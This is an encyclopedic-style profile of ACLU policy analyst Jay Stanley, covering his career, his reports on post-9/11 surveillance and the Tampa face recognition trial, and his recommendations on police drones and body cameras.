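# Jay Stanley: his career and writing as a technology policy analyst at the ACLU

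## Who is Jay Stanley, and what does he do at the ACLU?

Jay Stanley is a senior policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US membership organisation that defends constitutional rights through lawsuits, lobbying and public education. He has worked there on privacy and technology since August 2001. He writes mostly about surveillance, including street cameras, police body cameras, drones, face recognition and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. He also edits Free Future, the ACLU's blog on emerging technology. The ACLU says he has written or co-written hundreds of reports, white papers and posts.

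### An analyst among lawyers

The ACLU dates from 1920. By its own account, a small group founded it in response to that winter's Palmer Raids, in which the US attorney general had thousands of supposed radicals rounded up, many without warrants. In its annual report, the ACLU (2025) listed 550 attorneys, affiliates in all 50 states, and a separate advocacy arm organised under a section of the tax code that gives nonprofits more freedom to lobby.

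Stanley's training is in history, but most of his colleagues in the ACLU's Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project are lawyers. The project's staff page lists him as its only policy analyst, alongside ten lawyers, three paralegals and a technologist. One of the lawyers, Nathan Freed Wessler, argued *Carpenter v. United States* before the Supreme Court in 2017. The ruling requires police to get a warrant before they ask a phone company for a customer's location data. Litigators seek decisions like this that bind the police, but they need a client with a grievance, and usually have to wait until somebody has used the technology on that client.

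The ACLU's lobbying team in Washington tries to influence legislators and agencies. In an interview for *Jay Stanley*, a Plutopia News Network podcast episode, Stanley said the team tries "to stop bad things and encourage good things" and spends a lot of its time educating congressional staff, many of them in their twenties, about obscure technical matters.

Jay Stanley monitors emerging technologies, helps the ACLU think through their effects on civil liberties, and explains those effects to policymakers and the public, according to *Jay Stanley*, a profile from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Because his work as a policy analyst isn't tied to a client or a bill, he can write about a product before any police department has bought it, though nobody has to act on a white paper.

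The three kinds of work inform each other. In August 2016, Stanley wrote about a secret aerial surveillance program run by the Baltimore police. In April 2020, he wrote about the ACLU's lawsuit over surveillance planes in the same city. In an interview that year for *Privacy In Action*, a series from the privacy-focused search engine Startpage, he called the suit probably "the most important legal battle over the future of mass surveillance" in quite a while. He also told Startpage that the ACLU takes part in technical standards bodies, a less familiar way for advocates to influence a technology while engineers are still designing it.

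Stanley's job sometimes involves engaging with people who disagree with him. In May 2013, he appeared at a debate on surveillance cameras that, according to the think tank ITIF's *Jay Stanley* page, brought together supporters and opponents of the technology. He has also sat on federal aviation committees concerned with drones.

### From newswires to the ACLU

Stanley graduated from Williams College in Massachusetts and earned an M.A. in American history at the University of Virginia. He then worked as national newswire editor at the media company Medialink and as American politics editor of *World News Digest*, a news reference service published by Facts on File. His last job before the ACLU was at Forrester, a technology research firm, where he covered internet policy, the subject he has written about since. The ACLU biography that lists these degrees and jobs doesn't include dates.

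Stanley joined the ACLU "five weeks before 9/11", according to the project's staff page, which would be about 7 August 2001. The Commercial UAV Expo, a drone industry conference where he has spoken, also gives August 2001. Although the ACLU hired him before the attacks, much of his early work reads as a response to the security measures that followed.

Stanley did his early ACLU work in the Technology and Liberty Program. Barry Steinhardt, a long-serving ACLU official, launched it in 2002 as he turned his attention to post-September 11 surveillance. Peter Swire, who had been President Clinton's chief privacy counsel, described the change to a reporter as "a switch from offense to defense." The ACLU had been trying to expand civil liberties, and now the argument was over which new powers the government would get.

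Stanley's first titles at the ACLU were in communications. The ACLU (2003) called him Public Education Coordinator when it announced a report by him and Steinhardt that January. By August 2004 he was the program's Communications Director, according to an ACLU press release that also named him as the author of the report it was promoting. A later, undated version of the 2003 announcement, ACLU's *Big Brother is now a realistic possibility*, gives his title as "Public Education Director". He may have held that title in between, or someone may have edited the wording. So from early on he was writing the research as well as publicising it.

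Stanley was a senior policy analyst by December 2011, when Common Dreams (2011) carried an ACLU press release that quoted him under that title. He probably got the title earlier, since an undated contributor page at the California radio station KCRW pairs it with the older unit, the Technology and Liberty Program. This suggests that he was promoted before the change of unit, between late 2004 and 2011. The ACLU's *Annual Review 2011* (2011) lists the newer unit as "Speech, Privacy, and Technology" and groups it with national security and human rights under a "Center for Democracy". Besides surveillance, the newer unit handles protest rights, online speech, scientific freedom and openness in the courts, which helps explain why a privacy specialist has written so much about the right to photograph the police.

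### The people he wrote with

Steinhardt was the first and most important of Stanley's co-authors. According to *ACLU Attorney Fights Digital Surveillance*, a newspaper profile by Jesdanun from April 2003, he spent the 1980s with ACLU chapters in Vermont and Pennsylvania and became associate director of the national organisation in 1991. His interest in technology began in 1994, when Carnegie Mellon University tried to restrict online newsgroups that carried pornographic pictures. Steinhardt called this his "eureka moment", when he saw that the internet would become the medium for speech and political action. Marjorie Heins, a former colleague, recalled that he got the ACLU thinking about technology when many of its staff barely had email.

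Steinhardt also spent 1998–99 on leave as head of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a smaller digital rights group. Mike Godwin, a former EFF lawyer, told Jesdanun that the ACLU could mount legal challenges all over the country, which none of the startup organisations had the money or staff to do. Steinhardt later retired from the ACLU and became a senior adviser to Privacy International, a London campaign group, according to *Barry Steinhardt*, a profile from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

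Catherine Crump, who wrote the ACLU's 2011 report on police drones with Stanley, was a staff attorney at the ACLU for nearly nine years, according to *Catherine Crump*, a speaker biography from the debating organisation Open to Debate. She litigated cases on electronic surveillance and testified before Congress and the European Parliament. She has since worked on criminal justice policy in the White House, and Stanford CIS now lists her as a clinical professor at UC Berkeley's law school.

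Mike German, a former FBI agent, was appointed policy counsel in the ACLU's Washington Legislative Office, its lobbying arm, in 2006. He moved to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, in 2014. In *Drastic Measures Required*, German and Stanley (2011) urged Congress to overhaul the secrecy laws and increase its oversight of the security agencies. Much of the report is about Congress's power over executive secrecy and the obstacles to using it. German's FBI background made him a useful co-author for that argument, because critics could not easily claim that he didn't know how the agencies worked.

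### Free Future

Stanley launched the ACLU blog Free Future on 23 April 2012. In his opening post, he wrote that in more than ten years at the organisation he had watched colleagues produce excellent work, most of which reached very few people, such as a judge, some congressional staff or a room of people at a meeting in Montana. He thought a blog could bring more of it to the public. He also thought that the ACLU, with people in every state, often heard about local uses of technology before the national press did.

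He promised to cover subjects ranging from government surveillance and internet advertising to DNA, biometrics and photographers' rights. The stated aim was to ensure that new technology would enhance "individual freedom, control, and self-determination" and not compromise them. He also wanted guest writers, "not necessarily just those with whom we agree", and a forum for deeper discussion instead of "another platform for talking points".

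One entry that fits that launch-day promise is from April 2015, when the chief executive of ShotSpotter answered questions about his company's gunshot detectors, which use microphones to listen for shots across a neighbourhood. Stanley had set out the ACLU's view of such devices in 2012. The 2015 entry gave the company a hearing before he published a list of four problems with its system in 2021.

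Stanley still shares the ACLU's *Free Future* blog with colleagues. In December 2025, its home page listed 26 posts from roughly the previous five months, at least 16 of them by Stanley. The top post was by a colleague, the technologist Daniel Kahn Gillmor, who announced it on his personal site in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*. The blog has had a newsletter since November 2025.

### How much he writes

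The ACLU keeps a list of Stanley's writing for the organisation that runs from January 2002 to March 2025. A count by year gives a striking curve. (A white paper, here, is a policy paper that is usually shorter than a full report.)

| Year | Entries | Reports and white papers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 26 | 2 |
| 2012 | 88 | 0 |
| 2013 | 65 | 1 |
| 2014 | 41 | 0 |
| 2015 | 38 | 1 |
| 2016 | 27 | 0 |
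| 2017 | 27 | 0 |
| 2018 | 20 | 1 |
| 2019 | 14 | 1 |
| 2020 | 14 | 3 |
| 2021 | 11 | 2 |
| 2022 | 10 | 1 |
| 2023 | 12 | 2 |
| 2024 | 9 | 2 |

The total jumped in 2012 because of the blog. Of that year's 88 entries, 87 date from launch day or later, so he was publishing roughly every three days. The annual total then fell almost every year, to about a tenth of its peak.

Stanley seems to have moved from frequent short posts to fewer, longer pieces, so the drop in entries is not good evidence that he slowed down. Ten of the 2012 entries are Friday round-ups of links, and none from that year is a report or white paper. The list has one such longer paper among 194 entries from 2012 to 2014, and ten among 56 from 2020 to 2024. It does not show how much work went into the short posts or the longer pieces, and it is incomplete. It omits *Even Bigger, Even Weaker*, in which Stanley and Steinhardt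 (2007) updated their earlier report on the surveillance society, the ACLU's term for a country in which most of what people do is recorded and can be linked together.

The decline has also reversed. Successive versions of his ACLU author page show at least 16 posts between 23 July and 4 November 2025, more than in any full year since 2018. Later versions show 20 posts between 13 February and 28 August 2026. Half of those 20 are about drones or license plate readers, camera systems that record the license plates of passing vehicles, with the time and place, in a searchable database. Several are about Flock Safety, a company that sells the readers to police departments and that Stanley has been writing about since 2022.

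### What he writes about

His work centres on surveillance, but he has always covered other subjects too. He has argued for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favour some traffic over others, since a 2002 report on broadband monopolies, and in 2018 he wrote a report on how local governments could provide internet access themselves. He has followed the Transportation Security Administration's airport screening from body scanners and passenger profiling to face recognition at the checkpoint. He has written about epidemics since editing a report on pandemic planning in 2008, and eight of his 14 entries for 2020 concern Covid-19. In 2021 he wrote a full report on digital driver's licenses, which put an official identity document on a phone, and he has returned to the subject regularly since. In 2023 he set out the conditions under which a public digital currency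 might be acceptable.

That last paper, *Paths Toward an Acceptable Public Digital Currency*, is fairly typical of Stanley's work in that it doesn't reject a new technology outright. In a 2013 white paper, he called police body cameras a potential "win for all", given the right policies. In March 2026, he made a case for drones for ordinary people, not only for police and corporations. Some of his other pieces are harder to categorize, including a civil liberties argument for some gun restrictions (2018), a defence of "dumb" devices over smart ones (2015), and a post on whether surveillance would change fiction (2012).

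Stanley has written about face recognition throughout this period. The first entry on the ACLU's list, dated 3 January 2002, is a paper on the technology's failure in Tampa, Florida, where the police had tried it on the public. In April 2026 he wrote about the New Orleans police, who were still using live face recognition despite a city law.

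## What did he and Barry Steinhardt argue after September 11?

In his early reports on surveillance, several of them written with Steinhardt, Stanley argued that the technology on sale after the attacks didn't work. He also argued, in slight tension with this, that the United States was close to building a surveillance system that would be all too effective.

### The Tampa trial

On 29 June 2001, before the attacks, police in Tampa, Florida, began using face recognition on people walking through the Ybor City district. By the time Stanley and Steinhardt (2002) reported on the results in *Drawing a Blank* the following January, airports in Boston, Providence and elsewhere were installing similar systems to catch terrorists. The Tampa trial was one of the first outside a laboratory, so its records were relevant well beyond Florida.

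The software, FaceIt, came from Visionics, a New Jersey company. It measured features such as the distance between the eyes and the angle of the jaw, and stored the results in a file called a template. It compared the template with photographs in a police database and gave each pair a similarity score. The operator chose a threshold, and any score above it set off an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also produces more false positives (alarms for wrong matches).

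In August 2001 the ACLU of Florida requested the trial's records under the state's open-records law. In December the police handed over the operators' logs for 12 July to 11 August. Operators had noted 14 alarms on four days in July, and all were false. Two matched a passer-by to a photograph of someone of the opposite sex. The officers ruled out three more because of obvious differences in age, weight or the like, and wrote only "not subject" beside the other nine. The sheets are blank after 20 July. Stanley and Steinhardt suggested that the department had raised the threshold, that officers had stopped writing down false alarms, or both. A Tampa detective, Bill Todd, confirmed to the ACLU that the system had never correctly identified anyone and had been out of service since 11 August.

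The lack of hits is weak evidence that the software failed, because it checked so few faces. Operators had to zoom in on each face by hand, and a *St. Petersburg Times* reporter who visited in July found that one of them captured 457 faces in a night. An estimated 125,000 people visited Ybor City on a typical Friday, so the software checked about one visitor in 270. If 50 people from the database had been in the crowd and the operator had picked faces at random, there was roughly a one-in-six chance that the software would check any of the 50, so even a perfect system would usually have found nobody.

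In *ACLU Says Facial Recognition Technology Invasive, Ineffective* (2002), Visionics spokesperson Frances Zelazny told Security Sales & Integration that perhaps no criminal had been in Ybor City while the facial recognition system was on. She compared the system to a metal detector because a person had to check every match.

The newspaper reporter also wrote that the alarm sounded about five times a night, or around once for every 90 faces. At that rate, scanning the whole Friday crowd would have set off nearly 1,400 alarms, and the police would have spent the night clearing mistakes. They could avoid this by scanning very few people, but then they would find nobody they were looking for.

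Todd blamed the suspension on a redistricting that left new officers to train, and said the department would start using the system again. Stanley and Steinhardt didn't believe that professionals would have left a valuable crime-fighting tool idle for such a reason. They were wrong about whether the police would resume, because they did. The department upgraded the system in 2002 to scan for faces with six cameras at once instead of one and to perform better in low light, according to Krause in *Fla. Police Eliminate Controversial Facial-Recognition System*, but another year passed without a match.

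Tampa dropped the software in August 2003, and the police chief cited the lack of arrests, not privacy. Stanley and Steinhardt had been right about the more important question, whether the software worked in practice. Still, a police captain told Krause that the department had run controlled tests, adding people's faces to the database and sending them to Ybor City, and that FaceIt had picked out about 80 percent of them. He said the manufacturer could better explain why it had found nobody in real use. If the operators knew whom to look for, the tests skipped the hardest part of the job, which was spotting someone they didn't expect. The 36 ordinary cameras stayed up, and police said they had led to several arrests.

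### No benefit, no trade-off

After September 11, when people often discussed surveillance as trading some privacy for some safety, Stanley and Steinhardt wanted evidence that it would make people safer before they would discuss how much privacy to give up. In the ACLU's *Poor Performance of Tampa's Face-Recognition Technology* (2002), Steinhardt said the first question was "whether the system will actually improve our safety". Intrusive surveillance reduces liberty, so its supporters need to show a benefit large enough to justify it. If there is no benefit, nobody has to decide how much privacy a given amount of safety is worth. The argument was shrewd in early 2002 because it didn't ask frightened people to accept more risk.

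Other trials of the period supported this argument. In the ACLU's *Flaws in Face-Recognition at Palm Beach Airport* (2002), the organisation's Florida legal director drew the same lesson from the test there. At Boston's Logan Airport, an independent contractor found so many false alarms that a single workstation needed at least two people, according to a report the ACLU obtained in 2003.

Visionics responded by accusing "special interests" of misleading the public, and said that a human operator could easily clear false alarms. Steinhardt replied in *ACLU Says Manufacturer is Blaming the Messenger for Failure of Face-Recognition Technology* that this was an admission that the software was no better than people at recognising faces. He also said that nobody had good recent photographs of most members of al-Qaeda, a problem that better software would not fix.

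An argument that a technology doesn't work holds only until the technology improves. Stanley told Reason, for its article *Fake IDs*, that a reliable face recognition package was for the time being "science fiction, which is not our line of work". By 2009 that was out of date for at least some uses. In Pinellas County, next to Tampa, the sheriff's system led to hundreds of arrests a year, according to a document from the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs. In one case, Miami police sent a picture of a bank robbery suspect who had given them a homeless shelter ID. Within minutes the system matched it to a 2003 booking photo under another name, and police in St. Louis arrested him the next day.

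Pinellas doesn't vindicate the Tampa trial, because comparing one suspect's picture with booking photos is much easier than picking strangers out of a crowd at night. But anyone who had opposed face recognition only because it failed would have had little argument left. Bowyer (2004) had already raised the harder problem that technology that worked well enough could be valuable against terrorism and also give governments a powerful means of invading privacy.

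Stanley and Steinhardt also objected to face recognition that works. They argued that it needs no knowledge or consent from the person scanned, that cameras could already view a face from more than 100 yards away, and that operators would abuse it. They stated in a footnote that the ACLU had no evidence of misuse in Tampa. Their evidence of abuse came from elsewhere, including a *Detroit Free Press* investigation which found that Michigan officers had used a police database to stalk women and track estranged spouses.

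Their best evidence for this argument was Tampa's own written guidelines, which let officers add someone to the database because of a past record, or because contact with that person might yield "valuable intelligence". Someone not wanted by the police could therefore set off an alarm by going out for the evening, and more accurate software would make that more likely. Stanley and Steinhardt opposed singling people out this way, and wrote that if the country was going to do it, it should decide so openly and not leave the decision to local police departments. This argument is more durable than the one about false alarms, but they gave it only a few paragraphs.

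### *Bigger Monster, Weaker Chains*

In *Bigger Monster, Weaker Chains*, published in January 2003, Stanley and Steinhardt wrote that no technical barriers to Orwell's Big Brother remained. The monster of the title is surveillance technology, and the chains are the laws that restrain it. They argued that the country was weakening those laws just as the technology was growing more powerful.

Much of the argument is about combining records. A record that someone entered the office at 10:29 one morning is of no interest to anybody, but enough records like it make a detailed picture of a life. Stanley and Steinhardt thought that much of Americans' remaining privacy came from their records being scattered across many separate databases. They used the same idea to argue against the common view that people have no privacy in public. A woman who drives to a store, meets a friend for coffee and visits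 a museum is in public all day, but nobody else has an overall view of how she spent it unless she is tracked comprehensively.

On the law, they pointed to the Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks. It let the FBI demand a business's customer records without showing suspicion of a crime, and forbid the business to reveal the demand. The Privacy Act of 1974 barred the government from keeping information on citizens it wasn't investigating, but agencies could buy information they weren't allowed to collect. The Justice Department reportedly had an $8 million contract with the data broker ChoicePoint. Commercial privacy law offered little protection. A 1999 banking law let financial companies sell details of a customer's card payments and checks unless the customer worked through the paperwork to opt out.

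Their main example was Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search government and commercial databases as if they were one. They expected it to fail because so many innocent lives contain suspicious coincidences, and they expected officials to respond by feeding the computers more data, which would leave the country with "poor security and a super-charged surveillance tool". They predicted that a limited national ID card scheme would also disappoint, and that its poor results would then be used to justify extending it.

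This partly reconciles the two arguments, since it explains why a surveillance system that doesn't work might still be dangerous. Later events give it mixed support. Tampa upgraded its failed system once and then got rid of it. Congress banned the use of Total Information Awareness against Americans and later closed the program. But Stanley and Steinhardt reported in 2007 that several of its core components had moved to a branch of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is closer to what they had feared.

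The claim about technical barriers was overstated, since a footnote in the same report calls face recognition's success rate "dismal". The footnote cites a 2002 military trial in which the software had less than a 20 percent chance of recognising someone in its database. Steinhardt was more careful in the press release, which Scoop carried as *'Big Brother' is No Longer a Fiction ACLU Warns*. He said that inefficient databases couldn't be expected to protect privacy forever, conceding that they still did.

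The legal commentator Julie Hilden criticised the report for offering no constructive solutions. That isn't literally true, as its last few pages contain four proposals:

- Debate each new technology as part of a larger trend, so that the public sees the choice it is making.
- Pass a comprehensive privacy law that covers private companies, as other advanced industrial countries had done.
- Write binding rules for particular technologies. For cameras, these would cover when police use them, how long they keep the images and with whom they share them.
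- Revive the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, by applying it to new technology. The model was *Kyllo*, a 2001 Supreme Court decision that police need a warrant to scan a home with a heat sensor.

Hilden still had a point, because a legislator who agreed with all of the proposals would not have known what to put in a bill. The first is about how to talk. Stanley and Steinhardt themselves wrote that the second might never pass. The third lists questions that camera rules should answer, such as how long police should keep the images, but doesn't answer them. The fourth was up to judges.

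### Businesses and informants

In January 2003, Stanley and Steinhardt described how technical and legal limits on surveillance were giving way. Stanley wrote the follow-up, *The Surveillance-Industrial Complex* (2004), alone, and added a third limit, manpower. He argued that no government can hire enough people to watch hundreds of millions of others, so the US government was enlisting outsiders. He covered four themes: the recruitment of individuals as informants, pressure on companies to hand over or collect customer data, partnerships with firms that compile files on people, and lobbying by companies that stood to profit from more surveillance.

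The most striking case of recruitment was TIPS, a 2002 Justice Department plan to have truckers, letter carriers, utility workers and others report suspicious activity. The pilot alone would have signed up a million people in ten cities, or one resident in 24. Stanley noted that the East German secret police had recruited as many as one citizen in 50. Congress stopped TIPS, but he found similar, smaller programs still running. One trained truck drivers to report dangers on the highway. In another, police near Cincinnati taught real estate agents to watch for anything suspicious on their rounds.

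The report also has a better argument that surveillance doesn't work. Stanley wrote that terrorists are so rare that searching everyone's records for them is hopelessly unreliable, and that investigators do better to work outward from known leads and suspects. Better software or lighting might have fixed the problem in Tampa, but even a very accurate system will raise mostly false alarms if almost everyone it checks is innocent. He also argued that, however well such searches work, the government should not invade someone's privacy without a specific reason to suspect that person.

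Alongside the report, the ACLU campaigned for companies to take a "no-spy pledge". Stanley urged customers and shareholders to put pressure on firms that cooperated voluntarily. But he said that even the most protective company was "helpless in the face of official demands" for its data. Such pressure could therefore affect only voluntary cooperation.

Stanley looked to Congress and the courts for the rest. The Supreme Court did not then recognise a right to privacy in records held by banks, libraries and other third parties. He expected the Court to change its position eventually, as it had on wiretapping after almost 40 years, but worried about what the security agencies would build in the meantime. The Court later extended privacy protection to some of these records in *Carpenter*, a phone-location case that his colleague Wessler argued.

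By the time of the 2007 update, *Even Bigger, Even Weaker*, journalists had revealed that the NSA was tapping Americans' calls without warrants and compiling a huge database of calling records with the help of phone companies. Stanley and Steinhardt set a "Surveillance Society Clock", modelled on the nuclear Doomsday Clock, at six minutes to midnight. The clock is a publicity device, and they don't explain in the text why they chose six minutes.

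In the update, Stanley and Steinhardt disputed officials' apparent assumption that it isn't surveillance when only a computer examines someone's messages. They argued that people fear surveillance because of its consequences, such as an investigation or a place on a watch list, and that a computer can trigger those as easily as a human can.

They also warned briefly that fusion centers, where police agencies in many states share information with one another and with private companies, could turn into a domestic intelligence agency. The centers raised both concerns from the two earlier reports, about linking scattered records and about enlisting businesses. That year Stanley and Mike German wrote a separate report on the centers, *What's Wrong With Fusion Centers?*

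### The unpublished paper and the gene patent case

In the same year that he told *Reason* that science fiction wasn't the ACLU's line of work, Stanley wrote an internal paper on how the ACLU might respond to cloning, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. The ACLU never released the paper, but Adam Serwer described it in The American Prospect in 2010, giving its title as *Technology, Liberties, and The Future*. Stanley asked whether free speech would protect people who went online to trade genetic "recipes" for cloning, and what the authorities should do about a sixth-grader who turns out to be an unauthorised clone of Jennifer Lopez. He also worried that employers might collect job applicants' hair or skin cells to look for genetic defects. Congress outlawed genetic discrimination six years later.

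In an American Prospect post introducing his article, Serwer wrote that the paper "ultimately led to" the ACLU's lawsuit over patents on two genes linked to breast cancer. By his account, the paper persuaded the ACLU's leaders that they knew too little about emerging science. Stanley told him they had decided they needed someone to monitor such issues and connect the organization with scientists. In 2003 the ACLU hired Tania Simoncelli as its first science adviser.

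Ledford, in *Tania Simoncelli*, describes how in 2005 Simoncelli told Chris Hansen, a senior ACLU litigator, that companies were patenting human genes, and he asked, "Who can we sue?" Young (2014) tells the same story in *Prelude to “Pigs Fly”*, a Duke University thesis based on interviews with Simoncelli and Hansen.

The evidence that the paper helped create Simoncelli's job comes mainly from Serwer's article and Stanley's own recollection. Young credits the post to Anthony Romero, the ACLU's executive director, and Contreras (2021), in *The Civil Rights Challenge to Gene Patenting*, starts the story with Simoncelli's arrival. Neither account rules out Stanley's influence, which is quite plausible because Simoncelli joined the technology program where he worked. But Serwer does not mention gene patents among the paper's topics, and they had existed for more than 20 years by 2005. The evidence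 shows at most that Stanley helped make the case for hiring Simoncelli, who then found the gene patent issue.

The ACLU and the Public Patent Foundation sued Myriad Genetics in 2009. Myriad's patents on the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes had let it control the market for testing them, at more than $3,000 a test. Most of the patent lawyers Simoncelli and Hansen consulted had told them they would lose. In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a naturally occurring stretch of DNA is a product of nature, and that nobody can patent it merely for having isolated it. But the justices held that companies can still patent cDNA, a form of DNA made in the laboratory.

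## What did he recommend on police drones and body cameras?

Stanley has accepted that police will use drones and body cameras, and has mostly pushed for binding rules before either becomes routine. He has been warier of drones than of body cameras, because body cameras can also show what officers did.

### The 2011 drone report

In *Protecting Privacy From Aerial Surveillance*, Stanley and Crump (2011) called for privacy rules on police drones before federal restrictions on flying them were loosened. They expected manufacturers, police and their allies in Congress to get those restrictions loosened. In December 2011, only a small number of US police departments flew drones, and each needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which set strict conditions. Miami's police, for example, could test theirs only over the Everglades.

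Stanley and Crump's central argument was that cheap drones would remove a "natural limit" on aerial surveillance. Planes and helicopters are so expensive to buy, fly and maintain that police could never use them to watch many people. With drones, police could start watching far more people without asking for any new legal power. Stanley and Steinhardt had made a similar point in 2003 about records scattered across many databases. In both cases, the difficulty of invading people's privacy had protected it, and technology was reducing that difficulty.

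The law offered little to replace the natural limit. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), police flew over a man's high-fenced backyard and saw marijuana. The Supreme Court held that they needed no warrant, because anyone flying over could have seen the same thing. Stanley and Crump found some hope in another 1986 case, *Dow Chemical*, in which the Court suggested that police might need a warrant to use sophisticated equipment "not generally available to the public". That is a weak basis for protecting privacy from drones, because drones become more generally available as they get cheaper.

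Stanley and Crump recommended these rules:

- Police should fly a drone only if they have specific grounds to expect evidence of a particular crime. If the flight would intrude on reasonable expectations of privacy, they should also need a warrant.
- They may also fly in an emergency that threatens particular people's lives, such as a fire or a hostage crisis, if the flight is limited in time and area.
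- Other agencies may use drones for work such as environmental surveys, as long as the footage isn't then used for law enforcement.
- Nobody in government should use drones for indiscriminate mass surveillance, or to spy on people because of their speech or protests.
- Agencies should not keep or share images of identifiable people without reasonable suspicion that the images show a crime or bear on an investigation or trial.
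- Drone policies should be written and public, and communities should decide on them democratically. A police department shouldn't get to decide just because it has won a federal grant.
- Independent auditors should check how often police use the drones, for what, and whether they are worth the money.

A legislator could have turned most of these recommendations into a bill. They are much more specific than the proposals in *Bigger Monster, Weaker Chains*, which Hilden had criticised as unconstructive.

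### "We already have police helicopters"

By March 2013, drone bills were before Congress and 30 state legislatures, and Stanley kept hearing that police had flown helicopters for decades without much trouble. He replied in *We Already Have Police Helicopters, So What's the Big Deal Over Drones?* (2013). A helicopter cost $500,000 to $3 million, plus $200 to $400 an hour to fly, so police used helicopters only where they needed them most. Drones could also do things helicopters couldn't, such as hover unseen outside a bedroom window, whereas a helicopter's noise warns people that someone may be watching. With so many people working on drones, he expected them to gain abilities that helicopters had never had, such as coordinated swarms and round-the-clock surveillance.

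Stanley's example of helicopter abuse was a New York police crew that used an infrared camera to film a couple having sex on a dark rooftop. The conservative blog Hot Air objected, in *ACLU finds domestic drones the worst thing evah* (2013), that such cases involved rogue officers breaking the law and were not a matter of public policy. This example doesn't support the objection very well, because Stanley and Crump had already reported that New York police officials denied any abuse and defended the filming as what police in helicopters are supposed to do.

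Stanley was wrong about prices, or at least far too early. He thought it easy to foresee a professional police drone costing less than $100, including maintenance. In *Drones For Them But Not For Us?* (2026), he wrote that the American version of an $800 Chinese drone costs three times as much. But he was right that police would buy drones in large numbers. About 1,500 police and sheriff's departments were flying them by late 2024, up 150 percent since 2018, according to Axios' *How San Francisco police use AI-powered drones* (2025). Stanley also cites a police drone association's estimate of at least 6,000, which would be a third of the country's roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies. The gap between these figures suggests that there is no reliable count.

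### "Let the courts handle it"

A drone bill in Washington state died in March 2013 after Boeing and law enforcement lobbied against it. Opponents of the bill and the drone industry's trade association argued that the courts could deal with any abuses. Stanley disagreed in *Five Reasons Why the Courts Aren't Enough to Ensure Drone Privacy* (2013). He thought abuse was foreseeable, so there was no reason to wait for victims. He also thought courts were slow, as the wiretapping cases had shown, and noted that Congress still wrote detailed rules after the Supreme Court finally protected phone calls in 1967. He added that nobody knew how judges would apply the old aerial surveillance cases to drones, and that judges often defer to elected legislatures.

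John Villasenor, an engineering professor at UCLA, had more faith in the courts. Villasenor, in *Observations From Above*, concluded from the Supreme Court's privacy cases that the Constitution would protect people from government drones much more than most people appreciated. But he didn't rule out new laws. He warned legislators that they couldn't predict how people would use drones, just as nobody could have foreseen all the uses of the early internet. He also quoted Justice Samuel Alito's remark that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were practical, which is very close to Stanley and Crump's natural limit. (He thanked Crump for her help, along with the trade association.)

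They disagreed mainly about whether to write detailed rules before anyone knew how drones would be used. The Baltimore case gives Villasenor some support, because a federal appeals court ruled that the city's aerial surveillance program, which used piloted planes, violated the Constitution. But that program covered a whole city. The ruling doesn't settle whether police may send one drone to follow a car or look at a rooftop, and most police drone flights are of that smaller kind.

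### From the report to legislation

On 20 March 2013, the ACLU submitted the recommendations to the Senate Judiciary Committee in its *Written Statement of the American Civil Liberties Union*, which carries the names of Stanley, Crump and two colleagues. The statement mostly repeats the 2011 list but adds a ban on armed drones, and notes that the Heritage Foundation and the national police chiefs' association also supported sharp limits on them.

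A small change in wording between the 2011 and 2013 recommendations may matter more. The 2011 version called for a warrant if a drone would intrude on "reasonable expectations of privacy", which the 2013 version changed to "non-public spaces". After *Ciraolo*, a court could easily find that someone has no reasonable expectation of privacy from the air in a fenced backyard, so police might not have needed a warrant to look into it under the 2011 wording. The 2013 wording seems to require one.

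Florida, Utah and Montana passed laws that generally barred police from using drones without a warrant or an emergency, and Virginia banned most government drone flights until July 2015, according to Brookings' *Civilian drones privacy and the federal state balance*. The first three states' warrant rules were stricter than those Stanley and Crump recommended, which would have let police fly drones without a warrant over places where nobody could reasonably expect privacy. This difference is a reason to doubt that legislators simply copied the report, and there is no direct evidence that they drew on it.

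In Oregon, the ACLU has used Stanley's work to defend an existing state law that requires police to get a warrant for drone surveillance, except in urgent situations. A 2025 amendment would have let police fly drones in a wide and open-ended range of cases. Abrams (2025) opposed it for the ACLU of Oregon in *Testimony in Opposition to Senate Bill 238* and attached one of Stanley's white papers in support.

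Stanley had less success with the FAA. It generally requires drone operators to keep their aircraft in sight, which makes routine patrols difficult. In 2021, an FAA committee was considering how to relax this rule. That December, Stanley wrote a white paper on privacy for the committee with EFF and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The FAA proposed new rules in August 2025. Stanley complained the following March that the agency had "steadfastly refused to engage with" the threat of delivery companies filming the neighbourhoods they fly over.

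### Drones sent to 911 calls

The white paper Abrams attached was Stanley's *Eye-in-the-Sky Policing Needs Strict Limits*, published in July 2023. It concerns programs that send a drone to the scene of a 911 call, often before any officer arrives. Chula Vista, California, started the first such program and had reported more than 14,000 flights, some to fires and shootings and others for trivial matters such as a leak, loud music or a person hitting a garage with a ball.

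Stanley advised communities to hold off on new police drone programs until they knew how the existing ones turned out. He said departments that already had one should limit it to serious emergencies, publish every flight, and not record on the way to a call. He visited the Chula Vista police and believed them when they said they didn't want to use drones for routine surveillance, but he was more worried about departments that would adopt drones later. In one incident, a drone showed that a man reported to be waving a gun was holding a gun-shaped cigarette lighter, which made arriving officers less likely to shoot him. Stanley took such benefits seriously but didn't want to base policy on anecdotes.

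Police Magazine, a trade publication, replied in an August 2023 editorial that there was already enough evidence. It called the programs a resounding success that had probably saved lives, and praised Chula Vista and other departments for their transparency. It also argued that small drones' batteries were too weak for the surveillance the ACLU feared. Stanley agreed that Chula Vista was transparent, but only one of the dozen or so other programs he had reviewed published its flights. The battery argument isn't very strong either, because police can launch another drone when the first one runs low.

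San Francisco police went from dozens of drone flights a month in mid-2024 to more than 600 in February 2026, or over 20 a day, according to ABC7 News' *A look at SFPD's new drone program*.

The city's police also accidentally gave outsiders their best view so far of such a program. For about six months, live video from five of their drones was open to anyone with the web address, the drone news site DroneXL (2026) reported that July. Two security researchers found the feed and saved 48 hours of it. *Wired* showed Stanley the flights, which came to more than three hours of video, and he described them in a post that the ACLU of Oregon republished.

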